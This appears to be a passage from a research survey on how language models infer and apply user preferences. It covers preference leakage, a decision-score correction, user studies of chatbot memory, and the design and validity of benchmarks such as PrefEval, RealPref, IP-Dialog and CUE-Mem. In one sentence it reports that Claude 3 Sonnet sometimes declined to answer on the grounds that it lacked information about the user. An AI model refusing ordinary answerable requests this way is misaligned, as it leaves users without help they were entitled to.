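1. Knowing: nothing in the model's internal activity indicates that puns don't suit this letter.
2. Deciding: the information is there, but the model still labels the preference "Apply".
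3. Generating: the model labels the preference "Suppress", then writes the pun anyway.

The researchers tested four open models on BenchPreS and RPEval. They asked each model for labels only, for an answer only, and for labels followed by an answer. In a fourth version, the model chose the labels in a separate call, and the researchers added them to the answer prompt. GPT-5.4 rated leakage from 1 to 10, based on how much the answer reflected preferences it should have left out. The table shows the results on BenchPreS.

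| Model | Correctly suppressed, labels only (%) | Correctly suppressed, labels then answer (%) | Leakage, answer only | Leakage, labels then answer | Leakage, separate call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 84 | 19 | 9.33 | 8.62 | 2.71 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 79 | 66 | 9.04 | 6.87 | 3.32 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91 | 77 | 9.51 | 3.12 | 1.84 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99 | 90 | 9.44 | 1.83 | 1.06 |

Gemma correctly labelled 99% of the preferences it should suppress, but its ordinary answers scored 9.44 for leakage, even though the prompt for those answers included an instruction to consider what was appropriate in the context.

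To test the first stage, the researchers trained probes to read the correct label from the model's internal activity. They trained some probes on activity from when the model was only choosing labels, then tested them on activity from when it was preparing to answer. The probes scored 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers, compared with 0.5 for chance. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.5, and no preference appeared in both the training and test data, so the probes hadn't just memorized the examples.

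The models therefore still encoded the information when they had to answer, but they may not have used it. In some cases, a probe predicted with high confidence that a preference should be suppressed, and the model applied it anyway.

The researchers then compared the second and third stages by checking whether each label was right and whether the answer followed it. In 11 of 12 model-dataset combinations, models more often chose the wrong label and followed it than chose the right one and contradicted it. Wrong decisions were also the most common error in two reasoning models. Giving GPT-OSS-20B more time to reason barely changed its leakage.

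This is good evidence about answers that follow an explicit decision, but ordinary answers don't include one. Gemma's leakage fell from 9.44 to 1.83 when the model had to write labels first, which suggests that it may have hardly weighed the preferences without them.

The models were also much better at choosing labels than those in the original RPEval study. On the version of RPEval with explicit preferences, they correctly suppressed 74 to 81%, compared with 6 to 38% in the original study. The models are newer, and they chose between only two labels because the researchers merged "Support" and "Dominate" into "Apply". Removing the middle option probably made the task easier. In the original study, Qwen2.5-7B was right on 84% of the "Support" cases but did badly on the other two labels, so it seems to have chosen "Support" for almost everything.

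### The shift towards "Apply"

A model that wrongly applies more preferences may have become worse at telling which ones fit, or it may have become more willing to apply all of them. To separate these explanations, the researchers calculate a decision score from the probabilities the model gives the two labels:

s = log p(Apply) − log p(Suppress)

A positive score favours "Apply" and a negative one favours "Suppress". The researchers measure the score under three sets of instructions: choose labels only, choose labels and then write a fixed sentence, or choose labels and then write an answer. They measure it before the model starts the second task, so the only difference is what the model has been told to do next. They also fill in the correct labels for any earlier preferences so that one mistake can't cause another.

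The prospect of writing an answer raised the score by between 0.30 and 5.17 in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The prospect of writing a fixed sentence changed it by between −1.07 and +0.19, so having a second task doesn't explain the shift.

For Ministral 3 14B on BenchPreS, the average shift in log-odds was 2.44. If that model gives "Apply" a 20% probability for the pun when it only has to choose a label, the log-odds are log(0.2 ÷ 0.8) = −1.39. Adding 2.44 raises them to 1.05, or a probability of 74%, so "Apply" becomes the more likely choice even though the model has no new information about the bank.

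The ranking of the preferences changed much less than their scores. The researchers measured how often a suitable preference scored higher than an unsuitable one, and in 11 of the 12 combinations the change was within their margin of error. Nine of the changes were slightly negative, and some of the margins were wide, so the models may have become slightly worse at telling the two apart. But most of the effect seems to be a similar shift in all the scores, which leaves their order the same.

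A shift like this has a simple correction, which is to subtract it:

corrected s = s − λ

Here λ is the average shift, which the researchers estimated from 20% of the data. On BenchPreS, the share of unsuitable preferences that Ministral 3 8B suppressed rose from 15% to 71%, and Gemma's share rose from 86% to 95%. The answers improved less on the explicit version of RPEval. Leakage fell by 0.3 to 0.4 points for three of the models and didn't change for Gemma.

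The right value of λ depends on the model and the task. Gemma's shift was 5.17 on BenchPreS and 0.30 on explicit RPEval, so a correction estimated on formal letters could make it suppress far too many preferences in everyday chat. Making the decision in a separate call avoids this problem. It reduced leakage on BenchPreS to between 1.06 and 3.32, and the answers still reflected suitable preferences about as well, but it requires calling the model twice.

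### When the user only implied the preference

The implicit version of RPEval replaces the stated preferences with dialogues, so a model has to infer each preference as well as judge whether it fits. The table compares the two versions, with the explicit result first. Fulfilment measures, on a scale from 1 to 10, how well the answer reflects suitable preferences.

| Model | Correctly applied, labels only (%) | Correctly suppressed, labels only (%) | Fulfilment, answer only | Leakage, answer only |
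|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 80 / 74 | 81 / 68 | 6.78 / 5.96 | 8.05 / 6.93 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 95 / 78 | 75 / 66 | 7.03 / 6.36 | 8.21 / 7.31 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 98 / 82 | 80 / 75 | 7.90 / 7.19 | 8.87 / 6.21 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94 / 83 | 74 / 74 | 8.18 / 6.99 | 8.30 / 6.77 |

The models generally made worse decisions about implicit preferences, but their answers leaked these preferences less, probably because a model can't leak a preference it never inferred. If the chatbot had missed the joke about losing consciousness, it would have written a sensible letter to the bank, but also a dull birthday message. The models' lower fulfilment scores show the same drawback.

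Low leakage is therefore weak evidence of good judgement when preferences are implicit. Models that get better at inferring preferences may leak more of them unless they also get better at deciding when to use them.

In the implicit version, the model labels a whole conversation without naming the user's preference. A wrong label could therefore mean that the model inferred the wrong preference, or that it inferred the right one but misjudged whether that preference was relevant.

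Having the model decide in a separate call was also less effective on the implicit version, where it lowered leakage by 0.9 to 1.8 points, compared with 3.1 to 4.0 points on the explicit one. This is partly because the implicit version had less leakage to remove. A conversation may also be harder to disregard than a single sentence, because it contains much more than the preference.

### Which mistake users mind more

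The opposite mistake is to ignore a preference that the user expected the chatbot to use. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* treats this as less serious, because missing a preference only makes an answer less helpful, whereas applying an unsuitable one can expose private or embarrassing material to other people. That ranking makes sense for a letter that a chatbot sends automatically. It makes less sense in a private chat, where the user can usually correct either mistake and repeating a preference is tiring.

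Users complain both when a system forgets what they told it and when it makes too much of it. In *PAIR* (2026), a study of an AI companion, twelve participants said it forgot things, and one had to "list it all over again" on the same day. Another found that the companion assumed they regularly did things they did only occasionally. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), some people whose stress-management chatbot had no long-term memory asked for that feature. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) describes one user who liked it when their companion asked whether their latest batch of jasmine had dried, and another whose companion kept bringing up a painful experience. None of these studies compared how much the two mistakes bothered people.

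The best evidence comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which 87 people compared answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. A model answered each question twice, once with memories of that person and once without. The table shows which answer people preferred, depending on how strongly the prompt encouraged the model to use the memories.

| Instruction | With memories (%) | Without memories (%) | About the same (%) |
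|---|---|---|---|
| Use them only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3 | 40.6 | 16.1 |
| Use them where relevant | 38.7 | 41.9 | 19.4 |
| Use them whenever possible | 34.6 | 49.3 | 16.2 |

People liked the personalized answers less as the model used memories more freely. Even with the most cautious instruction, memories helped only slightly more often than they hurt. Results also varied by model: with the middle instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memories by 48% to 37%, but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without memories by 60% to 31%.

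The researchers chose pairs in which the memories made a large difference, so these figures don't apply to every question. When ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they favoured the same answer only 68% of the time. An answer's length and number of headings predicted people's choices better than the relevance of the memories did.

Automatic judges favored personalized answers much more often than people did. In comparisons where people had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memories 45% of the time, while GPT-5.2 chose it 67% of the time and a reward model 81%. A developer who relied on such judges could easily overestimate how much personalization users want.

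Other users may hardly notice personalization. *Tailored to you* (2026), which followed people over several sessions, found that personalization did not significantly change how appropriate they thought the answers were. Some answers could have improved while others got worse, leaving the average about the same.

So the evidence doesn't show that users always mind one mistake more, and the stakes probably matter more than any general rule. Let p be the probability that the user would want the preference applied here, b the benefit if they would, and h the harm if they wouldn't. Applying it is worthwhile when:

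p × b > (1 − p) × h, or p > h ÷ (b + h)

For an inferred preference, p is the probability that the user has the preference multiplied by the probability that it suits this situation if they do. Suppose the chatbot infers from the joke an 80% probability that the user likes playful writing. If such a user would want it in 90% of birthday messages and 5% of letters to a bank, p is 0.72 for a birthday message and 0.04 for a letter to a bank. Even if the user certainly liked playful writing, p for the letter would rise only to 0.05.

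If an unwanted pun does as much harm as a welcome one does good, the threshold is 50%, so the birthday message should include a pun. If an unwanted pun does 20 times as much harm in the bank letter, the threshold is 95%. That moves the decision score's cutoff from zero to log 20, or about 3. Subtracting λ doesn't make this adjustment, because it only removes the shift caused by having to write an answer.

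Ignoring a possible preference is sometimes riskier than acting on it. Suppose a user says that peanuts have been trying to kill them for years, and the chatbot estimates a 30% chance that the user means an allergy. If serving peanuts to someone with an allergy is at least 20 times as bad as leaving them out unnecessarily, the threshold for acting is below 5%, so the chatbot should suggest a recipe without peanuts.

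## How tests of implicit preference recovery are designed

Only the user knows whether the remark about peanuts meant an allergy. In a test of preference recovery, the researcher knows too, because the preference came first. Building such a test usually takes six steps:

1. Choose a preference, such as a dislike of jazz.
2. Write a dialogue that reveals the preference indirectly.
3. Check that a reader can recover the preference from the dialogue but can't guess it without the dialogue.
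4. Add unrelated conversation, so that the model has to find the hint as well as understand it.
5. Ask a question that a generic answer would get wrong. Someone who asks what to do in New Orleans will usually hear about jazz clubs.
6. Score the answer.

Guo and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to avoid commonplace preferences and to include some that aren't healthy or sensible, such as eating fast food late at night. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice would please a user who likes vegetables, but not one who likes late-night fast food.

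The question can also give the preference away. For a user who prefers employers that offer unlimited sick days, Guo and colleagues recommend asking for a suitable employer in Seattle rather than asking which companies have the most generous sick leave.

The third step needs two checks, because a hint can be too obscure or too easy to guess. RealPref's "easy test" gives the question with only the relevant dialogue, and people and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite nearly always passed it. Its "blind test" gives the question without any dialogue, so a high score suggests the answers are too easy to guess. PersonaMem-v2 similarly discards questions that a model can answer without the history.

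### PrefEval as a worked case

Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, introduced PrefEval, which has 1,000 pairs of a preference and a question on 20 everyday topics. The jazz example is theirs. Each preference comes in three forms, for a total of 3,000 test cases:

- **Explicit:** the user states the preference in one sentence.
- **Choice-based:** the chatbot offers several options, and the user accepts or rejects some of them.
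- **Persona-driven:** the user discusses something else for four to eight turns and reveals the preference in a single sentence. In one example, a school librarian planning a reading event mentions needing a gluten-free snack.

All three forms lead to the same question, so a difference in scores should come from the form, not the topic. For the unrelated conversation, Zhao and colleagues used up to about 100,000 tokens of real chats from LMSYS.

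In the main task, the model answers in its own words. Claude 3 Sonnet, the LLM judge, then makes four yes-or-no checks, which combine into four types of error:

| Error | Violates the preference? | Acknowledges a preference? | Invents a preference? | Helpful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | Yes | No | n/a | Yes |
| Invented preference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inconsistent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
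| Unhelpful | No | Yes or no | n/a | No |

An answer counts as correct if it avoids four errors. If the user dislikes jazz, a plain list of jazz clubs is an unaware answer. Introducing the list with "Since you love jazz" is an invented preference, and introducing it with "Since you don't like jazz" is inconsistent. An apology for not knowing the user's tastes, with no suggestions, is unhelpful.

These categories help locate the faulty step, since an inconsistent answer shows that the model recovered the preference but failed to apply it. However, a correct answer doesn't have to acknowledge the preference, so a model that recommends a swamp tour by chance also passes.

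How often a model satisfies a preference without using it probably depends on the topic. When users stated their preferences explicitly and the model got no reminder, Mixtral 8x7B scored 42% on questions about pets but 9% on restaurants. In one of the pet questions, a user who is afraid of birds wants an interactive pet for an apartment. A model would suggest cats to many people who asked this, even if they hadn't mentioned a fear of birds.

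Zhao and colleagues checked 200 of the judge's evaluations by hand and found that 5% were wrong. That sounds small, but its effect depends on the score. Suppose the judge reverses the right verdict 5% of the time, whether the answer is good or bad. A model that really follows 5% of preferences would then score:

0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%

Half of its apparent successes would be mistakes by the judge. A model that really follows 95% would score 90.5%, a much smaller relative distortion.

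### PrefEval's scores in 2024

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over all topics, with ten turns (about 3,000 tokens) between the preference and the question. The prompt included a one-sentence reminder to consider the earlier discussion and give an answer consistent with the user's preference.

| Model | Explicit | Choice-based | Persona-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99 | 91 | 93 |
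| Mixtral 8x7B | 93 | 76 | 85 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 92 | 80 | 61 |
| Mistral 7B | 90 | 69 | 72 |
| Llama 3 8B | 85 | 67 | 57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 46 | 50 | 21 |

These models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the pattern is still useful for judging the test. Implicit forms were harder for five of the six models, but the harder of the two implicit forms varied from model to model. A single score for "implicit preferences" would hide this variation.

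Without the reminder, no model in the table scored above 18% on any form. Zhao and colleagues emphasise in their summary that most models fell below 10% at this length. In their detailed results, most models did so on the implicit forms, but only Llama 3 8B did on the explicit form.

On restaurant questions with explicit preferences, GPT-4o scored 7% without the reminder and 98% with it. As with RealPref's reminder, the gain shows that the model could already recover the preference. Scores without a reminder therefore largely measure whether a model applies the preference on its own, so the low scores aren't good evidence that the models couldn't recognise preferences.

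The reminder also changed the kinds of mistakes models made. Most errors without help were answers that showed no awareness of the user's preference. When prompts drew attention to preferences, some models began to invent them, and Claude 3 Sonnet sometimes declined to answer on the grounds that it lacked information about the user.

In much longer conversations, the form of the preference made little difference. With 300 turns in between, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 55% with the reminder for both explicit and choice-based preferences, and 56% for persona-driven ones. At that length, finding the relevant passage was probably harder than interpreting it, so a test that combines hints with very long histories can mostly measure retrieval.

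Adding more preferences to the conversation helped Claude 3 Sonnet follow the first one, even when a second preference conflicted with it. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the extra preferences led the model to pay more attention to preferences generally. If so, a test that places a single preference among unrelated chats could be harder than a real history, where users reveal many tastes.

### How implicit PrefEval's hints are

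A user's choice can have several explanations. In one of PrefEval's dialogues, the chatbot suggests four video games, and the user picks *Horizon Zero Dawn* because *Undertale*, *Stardew Valley* and *Celeste* "don't quite appeal". The planted preference is a dislike of pixel art, which all three rejected games use. But they are also all two-dimensional games from small studios, so the user might dislike either of those traits, or might just want an open world to explore.

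Zhao and colleagues list as a limitation that a choice doesn't always reveal the preference behind it. They consider the resulting error acceptable because the strongest method scored around 90% in short conversations.

However, a high score doesn't show that the models inferred the right reason. A model that inferred that the user disliked small studios would pass because it would avoid most pixel art, but one that inferred that the user wanted an open world might fail by suggesting *Terraria*, which has pixel art. The test would reward only the first inference, even though both are reasonable.

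Other dialogues reveal too much. One user chooses an Italian restaurant because the other options seem too spicy, which is close to stating the preference directly. Another picks a salad bar and says only that the other places don't work for them, but the chatbot calls it a "great gluten-free choice", so the model can read the planted preference in the chatbot's reply.

Guo and colleagues make a similar criticism of both implicit forms. They argue that the choice-based users essentially pick an option and explain why, and that the persona-driven users state their preference outright while discussing something else. RealPref has a category much like the persona-driven form, called contextualised mention, and classifies it as explicit.

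The criticism applies to the restaurant and librarian examples but not to the video game example, where the user gives no reason. Some hints in RealPref are also close to direct statements, such as the user who would "rather" dance than count reps. "Implicit" evidently covers a wide range of hints, so a score for implicit preferences on one test can't be compared directly with a score on another.

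To check quality, Guo and colleagues asked people to compare 100 pairs of preferences and dialogues, one from each benchmark, without knowing the source. The evaluators found RealPref's more consistent and plausible in 69 pairs and PrefEval's in 13. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a newer model wrote RealPref's examples. The comparison also didn't test which benchmark's hints are harder to interpret.

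### What the question format does to scores

RealPref tests each preference with open-ended, multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. In the open-ended version, the user might ask how to stay active. The multiple-choice version adds four suggestions. The true-or-false version adds one, and the user asks whether it would suit them. The suggestion is suitable in half of the true-or-false questions.

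Multiple choice has a weakness when the preference is a dislike. For the user who avoids gym routines, the four options are:

- community dance events, whenever the user feels like it
- group classes at a gym several nights a week
- a structured programme at home
- a weightlifting schedule

Three of these options are routines, so a model can pick out the dance events without knowing anything about the user. This odd-one-out shortcut is hard to remove because every wrong option has to include what the user dislikes.

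In the blind test, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 56.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. On true-or-false questions, which offer no alternative statements to compare, it scored 54.6%, much closer to the 50% expected from guessing.

A rough calculation shows how much this can inflate a score. Let k be the share of questions that a model answers by recovering the preference, and g its success rate when it guesses the rest:

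score = k + (1 − k) × g

If a model scores 80% on multiple choice and g is 25%, k is 73%. If g is 56.3%, k is 54%. The 54% figure is an estimate, because another model might be better or worse at spotting the odd one out, but it is more realistic than 73%.

Open questions leave much less room for guessing. Guo and colleagues found that the two GPT-5 models led the others by more on open questions than on either closed format. A closed question gives the model a particular suggestion to compare with the history, while an open question requires it to check the history without that cue.

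PrefEval also has a multiple-choice version, which shows an even larger difference. With explicit preferences, a gap of about 3,000 tokens and no separate reminder, six models scored between 42% and 74% on multiple choice and between 10% and 17% on open questions. The multiple-choice prompt contains its own reminder, an instruction to choose the option that matches the user's preference.

Scores on PrefEval's two formats correlated at 0.73 across models, methods and conversation lengths, so Zhao and colleagues recommend multiple choice as a cheaper substitute. It seems adequate for a rough ranking, but it would greatly overstate how often a chatbot respects its users' preferences without prompting.

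Closed questions and open answers together give more information about why a model fails than either format alone. Guo and colleagues suggest that a model with low scores on closed questions probably has trouble recognising or retrieving preferences. If it does well on those but its open answers show little awareness of the user, it can probably find the preferences but isn't using them. A model whose answers mention the right preference and then go against it has trouble planning the answer.

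### Scoring what the model inferred

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IP-Dialog*, measure intermediate results directly. Their benchmark is about attributes of the user, such as age, profession and interests, which the model has to infer from past conversations and use in its answer. It has 1,000 items across ten tasks, from recommending products to predicting behaviour, and four metrics:

- **Attribute type F1** measures whether the model picks out the attributes that matter for the question.
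- **Relative value accuracy** is the share of the correctly chosen attributes for which the model also infers the right value.
- **Task accuracy** compares the final answer with a reference, using a measure that suits the format.
- **GPT-4o-Score** is a rating from 0 to 14 for concision, personalisation, analysis and accuracy.

Suppose a child who loves music asks for something to do at the weekend, and the relevant attributes are age and interests. If a model lists age, interests and health, its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.8. If it correctly infers that the user is a child but wrongly infers that the child loves sport, its relative value accuracy is 1/2.

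These two metrics distinguish choosing the wrong attribute from choosing the right one but misjudging its value. They have to be read together, because a model that lists only age and gets its value right scores 100% on relative value accuracy even if it missed the music.

The final answers are harder to interpret because GPT-4o chose the relevant attributes and wrote the reference answers. The answer key therefore reflects its prediction of what a person with those attributes would want. In one sample question, the model must predict whether the user will attend a live basketball game this weekend. Nobody could know that from the user's age and interests, and a model could score well by sharing GPT-4o's stereotypes.

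Peng and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed human participants. The models may have been better at working out what users wanted, or they may have agreed more with the answers that GPT-4o wrote.

### Hints in pictures and sound

*CUE-Mem* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice evidence of what a user likes in the background of images and audio, such as pet supplies at the edge of several selfies or meowing behind a voice message. The benchmark has 20 synthetic users and 2,674 multiple-choice questions about possessions, habits, preferences and suitable recommendations. In the explicit version, the user mentions the information or makes it the subject of the picture, while in the implicit version it stays in the background and nobody mentions it.

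Heavy filtering was needed to keep each hint in the background but still visible. Automatic checks removed samples with technical faults, inconsistencies between conversations, text that revealed what the picture showed, or objects that were too prominent. These checks discarded 42.8% of the initial samples, and human reviewers discarded 22.1% of the rest, leaving about 45%.

Hu and colleagues also asked each of two models every question three times without the history. They removed a question only if all six answers were correct. This rule is lenient, because a question that models can guess correctly 90% of the time would still be kept almost half the time (1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47).

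The results suggest that guessing wasn't a serious problem anyway. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the explicit version first.

| What the model received | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 30 / 26 | 29 / 28 |
| Whole history, with pictures and sounds described in text | 77 / 38 | 72 / 38 |
| Only the relevant evidence, stated clearly in text | 85 / 81 | 83 / 78 |

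Accuracy in the first row is close to the 25% expected from random guessing, so the models needed the history. In the last row, they answered most questions correctly when given the evidence. In between, they scored about 40 points lower on the implicit version.

The table doesn't show which of three possible problems made the models lose points, because the condition in the last row removes all three at once. A description of a selfie might leave out the pet supplies, the model might overlook them in a long history, or it might notice them and not conclude that the user has a pet. People who read the whole history as text scored about 83% on both versions, so much of the difficulty probably lay with the models rather than the questions.

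Some questions in CUE-Mem have no answer in the history, and the correct response is to say so. GPT-5.4-mini, given the whole history, did this for only 17% of such questions in the explicit version and 72% in the implicit one. With a memory system called MemoryOS, it did so at least 98% of the time, but it answered only 30 to 35% of the other questions correctly. A system that always declined to answer would score 100% on the unanswerable questions, so that score means little without the scores on the other questions.

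### Threats to validity

Synthetic users give hints that suit the test. Guo and colleagues describe RealPref as a controlled diagnostic benchmark rather than a complete simulation of real behaviour. Part of the difference from real behaviour comes from quality control, which removes hints that confuse readers who are trying to recover the preference. Real users often make confusing remarks, but they also repeat themselves over months and correct the chatbot when it is wrong, so the synthetic version isn't obviously easier overall. The same doubt applies to the simulated users in CUPID and UserBench.

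A second threat is that the same family of models may both write the hints and interpret them. A model might accurately estimate how often its own family would use certain words to imply a preference, but misjudge how often people would. In IP-Dialog, an extreme case, GPT-4o wrote the questions, conversations and reference answers, checked whether the conversations reflected the intended attributes, and scored the responses of six models, including its own.

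Claude 3.5 Sonnet still came first, with an average task accuracy of 49.9% against GPT-4o's 49.6%. Any family advantage was therefore too small to put GPT-4o on top, but it could still have narrowed the gap. Testing this would require at least two writers and two readers. These scores are illustrative:

| | Model A reads | Model B reads |
|---|---|---|
| Model A wrote the hints | 80 | 72 |
| Model B wrote the hints | 70 | 78 |

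Both models average 75, but each scores eight points higher on its own hints than the other model does. A test that used only A's hints would make A look clearly better. A third row for hints from people would be useful.

LLM judges introduce their own errors. For RealPref, Guo and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4's ratings with human ratings of 100 answers and with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratings of 2,000. The overall correlations were 0.88 and 0.86, respectively. These are good evidence that the judge can rank answers, but weaker evidence that its scores are accurate, because a judge that always scored answers one point higher than humans did would still correlate perfectly with them.

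The scoring criteria can cause problems even if the judge follows them exactly. In RealPref, an answer can score above 1 out of 5 for awareness only if it mentions the user's preference. A chatbot that suggests a dance class without saying it remembers the user's boredom at the gym could get the lowest rating. Users who dislike constant reminders of what a chatbot knows might prefer that answer.

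PrefEval and RealPref treat what the writer of a statement meant as the correct answer. As with labels for sarcasm and dissatisfaction, the writer's intention is a better standard for preference inference than an observer's judgement, but missing an intention that no reader could detect should not be counted as a model's error.

Keeping only the items on which readers agree with the author avoids disputed labels, but it also removes the sarcasm that people miss. A test could instead record both the author's preference and the share of readers who recovered it. If only six in ten readers did, a model that is 60% confident in its answer has probably judged the remark well, whichever answer it chooses.

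### A test for sarcasm

The same steps could produce a test of whether models recover preferences from sarcasm. The design below is an illustration, not an existing benchmark.

A user asks what to pack for three days of camping. The chatbot produces a list of 60 items, and the user reacts. Each version of the scene changes either what the user said beforehand or the reaction:

| Version | What the user said earlier | Reaction to the list | Planted preference |
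|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | "We're taking the van. Last time I forgot the tent pegs." | "Well, you've thought of everything." | Long lists |
| Sarcastic | "I'm cycling there with one small bag." | "Well, you've thought of everything." | Short lists |
| Ambiguous | Nothing relevant | "Well, you've thought of everything." | Long in half the cases, short in the other half |
| Explicit, van | "We're taking the van. Last time I forgot the tent pegs." | "That's too long. I prefer short lists." | Short lists |
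| Explicit, bicycle | "I'm cycling there with one small bag." | "I like long lists. I'll cross off what I can't carry." | Long lists |

The sincere and sarcastic versions use identical words, so a model that ignores the context can't get both right. A model could get both right by ignoring the reaction and guessing from the luggage, but it would then get the explicit versions wrong, because in those the user wants the opposite of what the luggage suggests.

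Average accuracy over the four clear versions would be misleading, because a model that takes every remark literally gets three of the four right, and so does one that treats all praise as sarcasm. It is better to count a scene as solved only if the model gets all four versions right. Both models would then score zero, as would the one that guesses from the luggage.

People should write the scenes based on preferences they really have, and other people should try to identify those preferences from the scenes alone. Their answers would show whether the preferences can be recovered from the sarcastic versions and whether the ambiguous versions are really ambiguous. Removing the reaction, the earlier remark or both would show how much each contributes.

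The model first replies to the user as it normally would. In a separate copy of the conversation, so that the questions can't influence the reply, the researchers then ask what the user meant. There are four scores:

- **Polarity:** whether the user likes or dislikes the list.
- **Target:** what the user is reacting to. The right answer is the length of the list, not the choice of tent or the chatbot's tone.
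- **Confidence:** how probable the model thinks it is that the user prefers long lists.
- **Asking:** whether the normal reply checks what the user wants, for example by offering a shorter list.

Tests need to score polarity (whether the user likes or dislikes something) separately from target (what that something is), because a model can detect sarcasm and still draw the wrong conclusion, for example that the user dislikes camping when the complaint was about something else.

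The Brier score is a standard way to assess confidence:

Brier score = (p − y)²

The score is the squared difference between the model's probability that the user prefers long lists and the true answer, which is 1 if the user does and 0 if not, so lower is better. In the ambiguous version, half the users prefer each kind of list, so a model that assigns 50% always gets 0.25. A model that assigns 90% gets 0.01 half the time and 0.81 the other half, for an average of 0.41. The score therefore penalises a model for being confident when the dialogue contains no evidence of which kind the user prefers.

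Asking a clarifying question is useful when the user's statement is ambiguous and mostly wastes time when it is explicit, so the score could be the rate of asking in ambiguous cases minus the rate in explicit ones. A model that asks in 70% of ambiguous cases and 10% of explicit ones gets 60 points, and one that always asks gets zero.

A test like this also needs enough items. If a model judges polarity correctly in 80% of 200 independent items, the standard error is:

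√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200) = 0.028, or about 2.8 percentage points

If a model scores 80% on 200 items, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 86%, so a lead of two or three points over another model could easily be chance. If the items are 100 pairs of sincere and sarcastic statements, and the model tends to get both halves of a pair right or both wrong, the items provide less independent evidence and the standard error could rise from about 3 points to as much as 4. Testing both models on the same items makes the comparison more precise, because some items are hard for both. Halving the standard error by adding items takes four times as many.
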